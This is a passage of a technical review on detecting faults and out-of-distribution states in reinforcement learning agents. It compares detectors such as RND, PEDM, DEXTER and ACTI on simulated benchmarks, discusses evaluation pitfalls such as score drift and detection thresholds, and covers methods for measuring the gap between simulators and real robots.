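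Exploration bonuses can make this mismatch worse because they reward the agent for entering unusual situations. Once the agents trained by Burda and colleagues had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states remained rewarding because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Each visit slightly reduces the predictor's error on these states, although a deployed agent should probably raise an alarm in them.

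The obvious remedy is to train a new predictor on clean episodes of the finished policy. A dynamics model benefits from the more varied data collected early in training, but a detector for states outside the policy's experience should not be trained on that data.

### Can the predictor generalise too well?

A predictor that matched the target everywhere would never raise an alarm. If the target were the straight line $0.3 + 0.02x$ for a tilt of $x$ degrees, a predictor that can only draw straight lines would learn it perfectly from tilts below 20 degrees and have zero error at 70 degrees. Burda and colleagues answered this objection with the digit experiment, in which a predictor trained in the ordinary way did not generalise this far. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND, which are that the bonus gradually disappears as the predictor adapts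 and that the random target needs suitable starting weights.

Ciosek and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, prove that errors of this kind never underestimate the uncertainty of an ideal Bayesian learner. To see why, suppose the target's outputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and its outputs at a familiar state and an unfamiliar one have a correlation of 0.8. If we know only the familiar output, the best prediction of the unfamiliar one is 0.8 times the familiar value. The average squared error is then $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, which is exactly the Bayesian uncertainty, and no predictor can have a lower average without information about the unfamiliar state. A predictor that simply copies the familiar output has an average squared error of $2(1-0.8) = 0.40$. Ciosek and colleagues also show that the estimates converge to zero as data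 accumulate.

The guarantee requires the target to be a random draw from the same distribution that the Bayesian learner assumes for the real task. That distribution must be a Gaussian process, for which the uncertainty depends on where the data lie and not on their labels. The result is also an average over random targets, so a single predictor can still be close to its target by chance. For a target as simple as the straight line, the bound is valid but useless, because a Bayesian who assumes a noiseless straight line is also certain about the tilt of 70 degrees after seeing two points.

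In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) link RND to the ensembles described earlier. They prove that for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, RND's average squared error equals the variance of an ensemble, apart from a constant factor. An RND pair with $K$ outputs corresponds to an ensemble of $K+1$ networks, so two networks with 64 outputs each could replace 65 separate ones. The proof requires the predictor, the target and the ensemble's networks to have the same architecture.

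Unlike real networks, infinitely wide networks of this type don't learn features. In a simulation with ten training points, Zanger and colleagues found that the difference between RND and ensembles shrank as the networks became wider. They leave open how closely the two agree at ordinary widths. Even if they matched perfectly, RND would only be as reliable as ensemble disagreement, which is an imperfect guide to novelty.

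### Tests on trained agents

In *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023) tested RND directly as a measure of whether a state is familiar to a trained agent. Their agent pushes a simulated object towards a goal at the centre of a square 800 units wide, starting 200 to 300 units away. They trained two RND pairs alongside the policy for 20 million steps, one on the raw state and the other on features from the policy's network. They then started the agent at positions up to 700 units from the centre in each direction. It reached the goal from everywhere inside the training area but not from outside.

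The error of the pair that used features was lower nearer the goal, which fits how often the agent had visited each region, but the error of the pair that used raw states did not follow the agent's experience. Yoshioka and Hashimoto advise against RND for two reasons. First, the error was already low in some areas before any training, when every state is equally unknown. Second, the range of scores depended on the random starting weights, which makes it hard to set a general criterion for a well-trained state.

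The second problem seems manageable, since an engineer can use clean episodes to set a separate threshold for each network. The first is more serious, but its severity depends on the number of outputs. In Zanger and colleagues' idealised setting, the error of a single output is Gaussian, so about 8% of equally unfamiliar states would score below 1% of the average by chance. With 64 outputs, the standard deviation of the score is about 18% of its average, so scores that low practically never occur. Yoshioka and Hashimoto published maps of the scores rather than detection or false-alarm rates, so we can't tell from their test how often an RND alarm would be right.

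They propose an alternative that reverses RND. Two networks start out identical, and training pushes their outputs apart on visited states. A small gap means a state is unfamiliar, as all states are at the start. Training also pulls the outputs together on randomly generated states to stop the gap from spreading everywhere. This also lets old experience fade, which could reduce the mismatch with the finished policy.

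*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) also uses RND while the agent is running, to decide when an expert should take over from an agent that learns by imitation. The expert takes control when the RND error exceeds a threshold and hands it back only after the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps. Without this waiting period, the method tended to request many very short interventions. After each round, the policy and the predictor are retrained on the same data, which largely removes the mismatch in their training histories. In a racing game, a navigation game and a robot locomotion task, the researchers report final performance equal to or better than that of earlier methods, with less work for the expert. These results show that the error is useful for choosing demonstrations, but they don't measure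 how well RND detects faults.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* also avoids the mismatch by training the predictor only on a few successful runs of the finished policy. The predictor's networks receive the policy's internal summary of each observation instead of the raw camera image.

OOD-RL-Bench doesn't include RND, but two of its detectors are similar to exploration bonuses. One estimates the density of states, as pseudo-counts do, and the other measures ensemble disagreement. Mittag and colleagues fitted both on clean episodes of the finished policy, so the fitting data included no early exploration. Over the nine lander faults, the density estimate had an average matched-time AUROC of 0.730, about the same as ensemble disagreement. The false-positive rates at 95% recall were 61% for the density estimate and 64% for disagreement. The density estimate was the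 best of all eight detectors on the stuck engine control, with an AUROC of 0.919 and an average delay of 45 steps, but catching 95% of the faulty steps would still have meant flagging 51% of the clean ones.

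## Which detectors hold up in controlled comparisons?

Many comparisons of detectors for agents confound the effect of a fault with the passage of time in an episode. The experimenter starts a fault partway through an episode, labels the steps before onset normal and the later ones anomalous, and measures how well the scores separate the two groups. Nasvytis and colleagues tested DEXTER this way, and Aljaafari and colleagues did the same with DEEDEE. But many scores rise towards the end of an episode even without a fault. According to Mittag and colleagues, the errors of learned models typically grow late in an episode, particularly around contacts such as a touchdown. A detector whose scores rise over the episode will therefore seem to detect a fault even if the fault has no effect on those scores.

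### Scores that drift without a fault

Drift alone can give a detector an AUROC of 1. For example, if the fault always starts at step 166 and the detector's score is just the number of the current time step, every anomalous step scores higher than every normal one.

Starting the fault at a random step, as Nasvytis and colleagues do, helps less than one might expect. Let $t$ be the position in the episode, from 0 to 1. If every onset is equally likely and we pool the steps of many episodes, anomalous steps have density $2t$, and a share $2t - t^2$ of the normal steps come before $t$. The clock's AUROC is then

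$$\int_0^1 2t\,(2t - t^2)\,dt = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Some real detectors' scores drift almost as steadily as a clock. In the null test of OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of clean landings anomalous. A detector without drift should get an AUROC of about 0.5, but their Lyapunov detector got 0.81, and the five detectors mentioned earlier got 0.64 to 0.68.

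This detector uses an idea from the study of chaotic systems. It finds the stretch of clean data that most resembles the agent's recent trajectory and measures how quickly the two move apart over the following steps. For example, if their distance grows from 0.01 to 0.04, this adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the score. Apparently these distances grow faster in the later part of a normal landing.

Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. The density estimate had a null AUROC of 0.38, so its scores tended to fall during a clean episode, and a real fault would first have to offset that fall.

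One possible correction is to subtract the null AUROC from the measured AUROC and add 0.5. Mittag and colleagues report the corrected figure only as a diagnostic. The correction's weakness is that a detector with a null AUROC of 0.67 could score at most 0.83, even if it separated faulty from normal steps perfectly.

Their main remedy is the matched-time comparison. For every faulty episode, they run a fault-free episode with the same random seed, then compare the two episodes' scores over the same time steps after the fault begins. With this comparison, the Lyapunov detector's AUROC, averaged over the benchmark's nine faults, fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The average for PEDM, the ensemble that compares predicted and actual next states, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

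For example, suppose the clean scores in a six-step episode are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a fault starts after the second step.

| Comparison | Scores counted as anomalous | Scores counted as normal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the episode, fault has no effect | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| Matched time, fault has no effect | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 |
| Matched time, fault adds 0.5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.63 |

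The last row shows that drift still lowers the AUROC in a matched-time comparison. The fault raises the score at every step, but the AUROC is only 0.63 because it also compares scores from different steps, such as a faulty score from step 3 with a clean one from step 6. If the detector first subtracted the normal score for each time step, every faulty score would be 0.5 and every clean score 0, and the AUROC would be 1.

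Twins can be in different states at the same time step. If a weak engine makes the lander touch down 50 steps late, a touchdown in one flight may be compared with an uneventful step in the other, which will also make their scores differ. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such differences because the fault causes them. A deployed agent has no clean twin, so matched-time comparisons remove drift from the evaluation but not from the detector.

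It is hard to say how much drift inflated the older results. Drift can't explain DEXTER's success in ARTS, where the agent observes only noise and a clean episode has no phases. In a later null test on six tasks, Mittag and colleagues found that eight of fifteen detectors, including PEDM, separated the sham labels, but DEXTER did not. This is somewhat reassuring about DEXTER, although the six tasks did not include CartPole or Reacher, where most of its earlier results come from.

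### Nine faults and eight detectors on the lander

OOD-RL-Bench uses one trained lander policy and 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Mittag and colleagues apply five of the faults to recordings of clean flights, so the policy never reacts to them. They apply the other four during live flights, because a faulty engine changes where the craft goes.

Besides PEDM and the Lyapunov detector, the suite contains Mahalanobis distance, a density estimate, an autoencoder, ensemble disagreement, a CUSUM and a window-feature detector. The window-feature detector, which resembles a small version of DEXTER, computes statistics such as the mean, spread and slope over a rolling window of recent readings and scores how unusual they are.

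The table lists the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault. The delay can be at most 334 steps.

| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every reading | Recording | Window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly drop to zero | Recording | Window features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
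| Some readings shuffled in time | Recording | Window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings shift and scatter more | Recording | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Engine control sticks | Live flight | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every change in the state scaled up | Live flight | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Scaling builds up over 200 steps | Live flight | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
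| Scaling only on main-engine steps | Live flight | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

PEDM had the highest average AUROC over all nine faults, at 0.874, followed by the window features at 0.839. No other detector exceeded 0.73. The top two both had average false-positive rates of about 38% at 95% recall, so the choice between them depends mainly on which faults are expected and how quickly the detector must raise an alarm.

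Noise, dropped readings and shuffled readings are easy to detect because each disrupts the smoothness of a normal flight. The lander's height normally changes only slightly from one step to the next, so sudden jumps are visible even in a short window. A test like this is close to saturated, so it is of little use for comparing two good detectors.

Late readings are hard to detect for the opposite reason. They are all late by the same number of steps, so successive readings are still consistent with each other, and only the recorded actions no longer match. With a delay of ten steps, the state from step 290 appears next to the action from step 300. If the policy took the same action at both steps, the transition looks normal, so many steps that the benchmark labels anomalous may contain no evidence of a fault.

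The later study by Mittag and colleagues supports this explanation. On the same fault, a detector that used only states had an AUROC of 0.517, and adding the recorded actions raised it to about 0.68.

A fault that scales only the main engine's effect is hard to detect because the physics stays normal on every step where that engine doesn't fire, which lowers the AUROC, as calculated earlier for PEDM. The later study includes a variant of this fault that weakens the effect of one action instead of strengthening it. None of its fifteen detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 for this variant on Acrobot.

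Two detectors did worse than their designs would suggest. CUSUM should suit the scaling fault that builds up slowly, but its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.495, about chance. It also did badly in the later study, where it adds up each reading's deviation from an overall clean average. Height and speed deviate from their averages in every descent, so the total probably grows with or without a fault. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 0.649, partly because faults such as shuffled readings leave many individual states looking plausible.

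Mittag and colleagues point out that the density estimate succeeds with the stuck engine control because it responds to the unfamiliar places the craft reaches after repeating the wrong action. It does not identify the engine fault itself.

### Six tasks and sixty policies

Results from a single lander policy may depend on that policy's peculiarities, so in their later study Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for each of six tasks and repeated the whole procedure for every policy, including fitting and calibrating the detectors. The tasks were the lander, Acrobot, three simulated robots (the half-cheetah, the four-legged Ant and the humanoid) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The researchers compared fifteen detectors, including DEXTER and their own new detector, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI).

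They also chose the severity of each fault without looking at any detector's results. For each task and fault, they ran a pilot policy at many severity settings and measured the effect directly, for instance by how far the readings differed from those of the clean twin. They then defined five levels at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could achieve.

This precaution matters because the gap between detectors can depend on severity. At the weakest level, ACTI's average AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827, but at the strongest levels the gap was only 0.01 to 0.02. An experimenter who picked the severity after seeing such results could report a large advantage or almost none.

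The procedure also eliminated 15 of the 54 combinations of task and fault. For late readings on Acrobot and the three robots, the measured effect shrank as the delay grew, possibly because these bodies move rhythmically. If a gait repeats every ten steps, readings that are ten steps late are almost correct. On the robots, strong scaling of the physics made the simulation numerically unstable. On the lander, the action that triggered the scaling was too rare or too common in at least one policy's clean flights.

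Only four faults passed in all six tasks: noise, dropped readings, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues originally required at least six faults, but lowered the minimum to four after seeing which faults had passed and before running any detector. The main ranking is based on these four.

### How ACTI scores a transition

ACTI contains two networks trained on clean episodes. The forward model predicts the change in the state from the current state and action. The reverse model starts from the next state and the same action and predicts the step back to the current state. ACTI treats each model's errors as Gaussian, which turns them into probability densities $q_f$ and $q_r$, and subtracts their logarithms:

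$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The idea comes from physics, where researchers compare the probability of a process with that of its time reversal. Mittag and colleagues hoped that subtracting one log-density from the other would cancel out difficulties common to both directions. As an invented example, suppose the forward and backward log-densities are −2 and −3 in level flight, and −9 and −10 at a normal touchdown, which is hard to predict in either direction. A forward model alone would make the touchdown look suspicious, but the difference is 1 in both cases. If a faulty engine gives −9 and −4, the difference drops to −5.

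The second stage is calibration. From clean episodes, the developer computes the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the difference at each time step $t$. The detector then measures how far the current difference lies from normal in either direction:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

If the clean differences at step 300 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a difference of −5 gives $z_t = 3$. Ignoring the sign was essential in Breakout, where the AUROC was 0.922 with the absolute deviation, but 0.491 with the signed difference and 0.548 with its negative. The faults evidently pushed the difference up in some cases and down in others, whereas faults that simply made transitions harder to reverse might be expected to push it consistently in one direction.

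Finally, ACTI averages the latest 20 values of $z_t$. Suppose the clean differences are Gaussian and a weak fault shifts them by one standard deviation. A single value of $z_t$ under the fault then exceeds a clean one with probability 0.64. Averaging 20 values would raise this to about 0.95 if successive values were independent, but real values are correlated, so the gain should be smaller.

### Which parts of ACTI matter?

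The table shows averages over the four faults, five severity levels and six tasks. The last column is the median time to score one transition, in microseconds.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Delay (steps) | Scoring time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 | 1.7 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15% | 18 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 | 222 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24% | 12 | 0.6 |
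| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 | 18,439 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 29% | 132 | 18,439 |
| Window features | 0.898 | 22% | 39 | 14 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27 | 2.9 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 33% | 31 | 0.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% | 53 | 0.04 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 51% | 183 | 2.6 |
| Density | 0.715 | 61% | 47 | 38 |
| Lyapunov | 0.630 | 83% | 225 | 15 |

ACTI's lead over PEDM is statistically clear, but ACTI's comparison of forward and reverse models doesn't explain it. Mittag and colleagues tested ACTI-Forward, which drops the reverse model but keeps the calibration and smoothing. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and its alarms came about two steps sooner. It also did slightly but significantly better on a related metric that gives more weight to the share of alarms that are correct. A version with only the reverse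 model also performed about as well as ACTI.

They suggest two explanations. Calibration at each time step may already remove the expected difficulty of a touchdown, leaving nothing for the reverse model to cancel. Both models also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar for the second model to add much information. They recommend ACTI-Forward even though this goes against their original idea, which makes the result more credible.

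The gains came from simpler components. At the middle severity level, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.040, from 0.929 to 0.969, but added four steps to the delay. Calibrating each time step separately instead of pooling all steps added 0.009 to the AUROC. Using the actions added 0.010 across all severity levels and triggered alarms about six steps earlier.

These figures suggest that ACTI's advantage over PEDM has little to do with a better model of the environment. The single forward model in the table has an AUROC of 0.911. Adding the gains from smoothing and calibration gives

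$$0.911 + 0.040 + 0.009 = 0.960$$

which is almost exactly what ACTI-Forward achieved. The close match is partly luck, since Mittag and colleagues measured the two gains at only one severity level. But both steps would be easy to add to PEDM, and their study does not report such a version. Until someone tests it, we can't tell whether PEDM's ensemble and its 1,000 sampled outcomes are still worth the extra computation.

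The gain of 0.010 from using actions seems surprisingly small for a method designed around them. An early pilot with one policy and the usual comparison within episodes showed an apparent gain of 0.09, so this weaker evaluation would have exaggerated the gain ninefold. One reason the gain is small is that the trained policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the model can already predict the action from the state.

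The average gain from including actions probably also depends on which faults are tested. Noise and dropped readings can be detected without the actions, but late readings on the lander were almost undetectable without them. An engineer who expects delays therefore has good reason to keep the actions in the model despite the small average gain.

Mittag and colleagues also tried adding a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action, to detect when an agent reaches a new state while the physics stays predictable, such as the lander tilting 70 degrees. The combined detector's AUROC was practically the same as ACTI's, and its alarms came almost five steps later. But none of the four faults isolates that situation, so the result is only weak evidence about whether such a score would help there.

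### How far does the ranking carry over?

Three of the four faults in the main ranking corrupt recorded readings, and the fourth affects an actuator. None changes the environment's physics, which is the kind of change PEDM was designed to detect. Separate tests on the lander, Acrobot and Breakout do change the physics, and their results are less favourable to ACTI.

When Mittag and colleagues scaled every change in the lander's state, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.805 and PEDM 0.790. When the scaling built up gradually, PEDM was slightly ahead, with 0.729 against 0.724. On Acrobot with constant scaling, ACTI had 0.96 and PEDM 0.95. In Breakout with gradual scaling, ACTI had 0.808 and PEDM 0.667, but the window features beat both with 0.847.

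Breakout also strongly affects the main ranking. ACTI leads PEDM there by 0.104, compared with 0.007 on the humanoid and 0.049 on the lander. Without Breakout, the average lead would shrink from 0.041 to about 0.028. Each Breakout observation consists of four small frames, which a fixed random calculation turns into 128 numbers. Having so many numbers may put PEDM at a disadvantage, because one of its samples has to come close to the outcome in all of them.

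The ranking also leaves out correlated noise, DEXTER's speciality. Mittag and colleagues' tests use noise that is independent at every step, so DEXTER's ranking below PEDM doesn't contradict its earlier success. Neither study includes DEEDEE.

Both studies are preprints from the same three researchers, who also built the benchmark and one of the detectors. They chose their three main comparisons in advance and published results unfavorable to their own detector, so there is no particular reason to suspect bias. However, nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the matched-time comparisons, and all the tests took place in simulation.

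### Delay depends on the threshold

PEDM took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm in OOD-RL-Bench and 12.5 steps in the later study by Mittag and colleagues. The two studies used different faults and tasks, and also different rules for setting the threshold. OOD-RL-Bench used the highest score from held-out clean data, as Haider and colleagues had recommended for most of their tasks. Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the clean scores for PEDM and nearly all the other detectors.

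The threshold rule alone can make a difference this large. Suppose clean scores are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the mean to 1. The AUROC is 0.76 whichever threshold we choose. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores, 1.64, about 26% of faulty scores exceed it, so the alarm comes after about four steps on average if the scores are independent. If the threshold is the highest of 10,000 clean scores, typically about 3.8, only about one faulty score in 390 exceeds it, so about four in ten 334-step faults would end without an alarm.

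The faster rule raises false alarms on about 5% of clean steps. Random alarms at this rate would take 20 steps, so PEDM's 12.5 steps are only a modest improvement. ACTI's 11 steps are somewhat more impressive. Because ACTI averages over 20 steps, neighbouring scores are similar and its false alarms come in bursts with long gaps between them. Chance alone would therefore usually take longer than 20 steps to produce an alarm.

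In OOD-RL-Bench, the detector with the best AUROC was often not the fastest to raise an alarm. When every change in the state was scaled up, the window features had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899 versus 0.927) but raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. Under gradual scaling, they took 81 steps instead of 326, but the gap in AUROC was larger (0.799 versus PEDM's 0.869). Part of this speed again comes from their lower threshold.

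In the later study, DEXTER+C, which adds up DEXTER's scores in a CUSUM, took 132 steps to detect a change, compared with 46 for plain DEXTER. Accumulation is supposed to speed up detection, but here it was slower. Nasvytis and colleagues had compared DEXTER+C only with a CUSUM version of PEDM and published no delays for plain DEXTER, so readers could not see the problem in their results.

The comparison is slightly unfair to DEXTER+C, though. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold from the highest total in each clean episode, while plain DEXTER's threshold allows false alarms on 5% of individual steps. Limiting false alarms per episode is usually much stricter than limiting them per step, and closer to what an operator needs. A fair test would set both thresholds so that the same share of clean episodes has a false alarm, then compare detection delays.

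### Computing costs

A detector also has to finish its calculation before the agent's next decision, which leaves 20 milliseconds if the agent acts 50 times a second. Mittag and colleagues measured a median of 0.0017 milliseconds for ACTI and 0.22 for PEDM, both well within that limit. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds, depending largely on the number of readings, and would be too slow for some of the tasks without faster code or fewer features.

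Training time matters less, because the developer trains the detector only once per policy. The median was 7 seconds for ACTI, 44 seconds for PEDM and 16 minutes for DEXTER. PEDM took several times longer in the tests by Aljaafari and colleagues, with less than a third of the transitions in 30 full-length lander episodes. Training times from different papers therefore reflect the software, hardware and settings as much as the method.

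## Can a robot tell that reality differs from its simulator?

Most of the tests described so far begin with a stretch of normal operation. A robot that learned its policy in a simulator has no such stretch, because reality differs from the simulator from the first step. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists several causes of this difference. Simulators usually treat a robot's links as rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate under load. They model contact inaccurately, may use wrong physical parameters, and add errors by calculating motion in discrete time steps. Real motors also have friction, delays and backlash (play between the gears), and real camera images look different from rendered ones.

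A detector fitted to simulated runs may raise an alarm as soon as the real robot moves. The alarm would be correct but useless, since engineers already know that the simulator is imperfect. They need to know how large the gap between the simulator and reality is and whether it matters for the task.

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview, recommends replaying identical commands in the simulator and on the robot and comparing the responses. This isolates the dynamics, because no policy can react to a small early difference and amplify it. *DeepInsight II* (2026) instead compared complete humanoid controllers in simulation and on hardware, using 25 motion clips with three hardware trials each. Tracking errors were higher on the real robot than in simulation, but accelerations were lower.

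### Classifying transitions as simulated or real

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the gap for single transitions without learning a dynamics model. They train a classifier on recorded transitions from both sources to output the probability that a transition is real. By Bayes' rule, its odds are

$$\frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a,s')} = \frac{P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)} \times \frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a)}$$

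The last factor reflects only how often the state and action occur in each set of recordings, not the dynamics. A second classifier estimates this factor from the state and action, without the next state. Subtracting its log-odds from those of the transition classifier leaves the logarithm of the ratio between real and simulated dynamics.

Suppose the lander falls at 0.50 and fires its main engine 160 times in the simulated recordings and 40 times in the real ones. Its speed drops to 0.42 in 8 of the simulated cases and 24 of the real ones. The transition classifier should then learn a probability of 24/32 that this transition is real, or odds of 3. The state-action classifier should learn 40/200, or odds of 1/4. The log ratio is

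$$\ln 3 - \ln\tfrac{1}{4} = \ln 12 \approx 2.48$$

This agrees with the direct calculation, because the outcome has probability 0.60 in reality and 0.05 in the simulator. Without the correction, an outcome equally likely in both would score $\ln\frac{1}{4}$, or −1.39, and look simulated only because the simulated lander fires its engine at that speed more often.

The log ratio is what CUSUM adds up, with the simulator as the normal condition and reality as the changed one. Its average over real transitions measures the gap between the two in nats per step. But the classifiers need real recordings, so they can't detect a fault that hasn't happened yet.

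Eysenbach and colleagues added the log ratio to the reward, so that an agent practising in the simulator would avoid transitions that are unlikely in reality. Their "real" robots were also simulated, mostly with one joint disabled. On three of four tasks, the agent did at least as well as one trained directly in the altered environment, with a fifth to a tenth of the experience there. It did worse without the state-action classifier. It also did worse when they trained the classifiers without adding noise to the inputs, probably because the classifiers overfitted to the few "real" transitions. The estimate was evidently good enough to guide learning, but the experiments didn't measure false alarms.

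If the simulator is deterministic, a real outcome that differs from the simulator's prediction by even a thousandth is impossible in the simulator, so the ratio is infinite even if the difference is harmless. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the need for randomness as their method's main limitation and suggest adding noise to the simulator.

### Bounding the gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the gap as a distance. They put a robot in a random state, give it a random command and compare where it ends up with the model's prediction. After $N$ independent measurements, they take the largest error as the bound. If more than a share $\epsilon$ of all errors were above this bound, the chance that none of the $N$ measurements had found one would be at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$. With 600 measurements and $\epsilon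 = 0.005$, that is

$$0.995^{600} \approx 0.05$$

So with 95% confidence, the bound covers at least 99.5% of errors.

The model was a point that moves forward and turns. For the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a testbed at Georgia Tech, the bound was 0.198 in a unit that mixes metres and radians. Under the published speed limits, the model's state can change by only about 0.10 in one step. A single bound for all states has to cover the worst one, and here it is larger than any movement the model can predict in one step.

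Akella and colleagues then added random errors, no larger than the bound, to every simulated step and looked for a controller that still succeeded in at least 99% of random scenarios, again with 95% confidence. On hardware, it succeeded in all 40 reported runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on a four-legged robot. These results are encouraging, but by the same formula, ten successes in ten runs only establish a success rate of at least 74%.

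An engineer could also use the bound as an alarm threshold, although Akella and colleagues didn't test this. The guarantee would allow 0.5% of ordinary steps to exceed the bound, which at 30 steps a second could mean a false alarm about every seven seconds. The guarantee also covers only states and commands sampled as they were in the experiments, whereas a policy determines its own. The surface also matters, since *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), an earlier study of walking robots, measured different gaps in different environments.

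### Testing performance instead of inputs

None of these measurements shows whether the gap hurts the robot's performance on its task. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) therefore test the policy's cost, a number between 0 and 1 for each episode, instead of its inputs. They count a new environment as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training.

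The true expected cost in training conditions is unknown, but a method called PAC-Bayes can bound it. The developer fixes an initial probability distribution over policies, adjusts it using $m$ training environments and draws one policy from the result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that policy's expected cost is no higher than

$$\overline{C} = C_S + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln\!\left(2\sqrt{m}\,/\,(\delta/2)^3\right)}{2m}}$$

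Here $C_S$ is the average cost on the training environments, and $D$ measures how far training moved the distribution.

The robot then runs $n$ episodes in the new environment. If their average cost $C_{\text{new}}$ exceeds $\overline{C}$, the probability of a result at least this bad without a harmful shift is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-2n\,(C_{\text{new}} - \overline{C})^2\right)$$

The detector signals a shift when this falls below 0.05. A second version uses confidence intervals and guarantees limits on both false alarms and missed shifts. Either version can return "unknown".

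In one test, a robot arm learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a successful grasp scored as 0 and a failure as 1. With $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is at least 0.14, so even a policy that never failed in training would have a bound of at least 0.14. (Farid and colleagues give the bound as 0.1, presumably rounded.) If the policy then fails every time on a new object, the formula gives 0.052 after two attempts, just too high to signal a shift, and 0.012 after three. On the real arm, the detectors signalled a shift after three bowls. They did not signal one for real mugs in ordinary positions, but did when the mugs were spread over a range of 0.5 metres.

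The other hardware test used a small drone that had learned to avoid obstacles in simulation. It made ten flights in each condition. Neither detector gave a signal in still air, where the only change was from simulator to reality, but both did when a fan blew air at about 5 metres per second. The wind didn't show up in the depth images that the policy received, so no detector based only on the policy's outputs could have found it.

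The test in still air would have missed a moderate loss of performance, because ten flights trigger a signal only if the average cost exceeds the bound by about 0.39. Detecting an excess of 0.1 would take 150 flights. The experimenters had also kept the gap between simulator and reality small by letting the policy choose among manoeuvres recorded on the real drone.

The method's main advantage is that it does not flag harmless changes. In one simulated test, rearranging the obstacles left the drone's cost almost unchanged. Two detectors based on the policy's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%.

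Its drawback is that the robot has to fail, or come close to failing, before there is anything to detect. That is acceptable if the failure is a dropped mug, but not if it is a humanoid falling on a staircase. The guarantee also covers only one test on a batch of fixed size. Checking again after every attempt, as in the plots for the bowls, makes a false alarm more likely.

### How randomised training blunts detectors

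Engineers commonly prepare a policy for the gap between simulation and reality with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's friction, masses or motor strengths during training. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) points out that this makes policies robust to the gap without closing it. A detector trained on the same randomised data will also accept a much wider range of behaviour as normal.

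Suppose one step of thrust slows the simulated lander by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.002. An engine at half strength slows it by only 0.02, which is ten standard deviations from normal. If training varies the engine's strength evenly between 50% and 150%, the slowdown ranges from 0.02 to 0.06, and its standard deviation rises to about 0.012. The half-strength engine's slowdown is then only 1.7 standard deviations from the average. A better model wouldn't solve this, because training included half-strength engines.

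Detection is still necessary with randomisation, which prepares the policy only for what the engineers thought to vary. In hardware tests of a humanoid in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the policies trained with ordinary randomisation fell on rough terrain regardless of their training seed. Very wide randomisation ranges also cause problems. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a policy trained this way adopted a deep crouch and walked on its knees to stay stable.

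Detectors can still recognise conditions outside the range randomised in training. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) adds a training term to make an agent's value estimates differ more. On a four-legged robot, the variance of these estimates then clearly distinguished normal conditions from extra weight and slippery floors beyond the training range. Without the term, the variances overlapped heavily.

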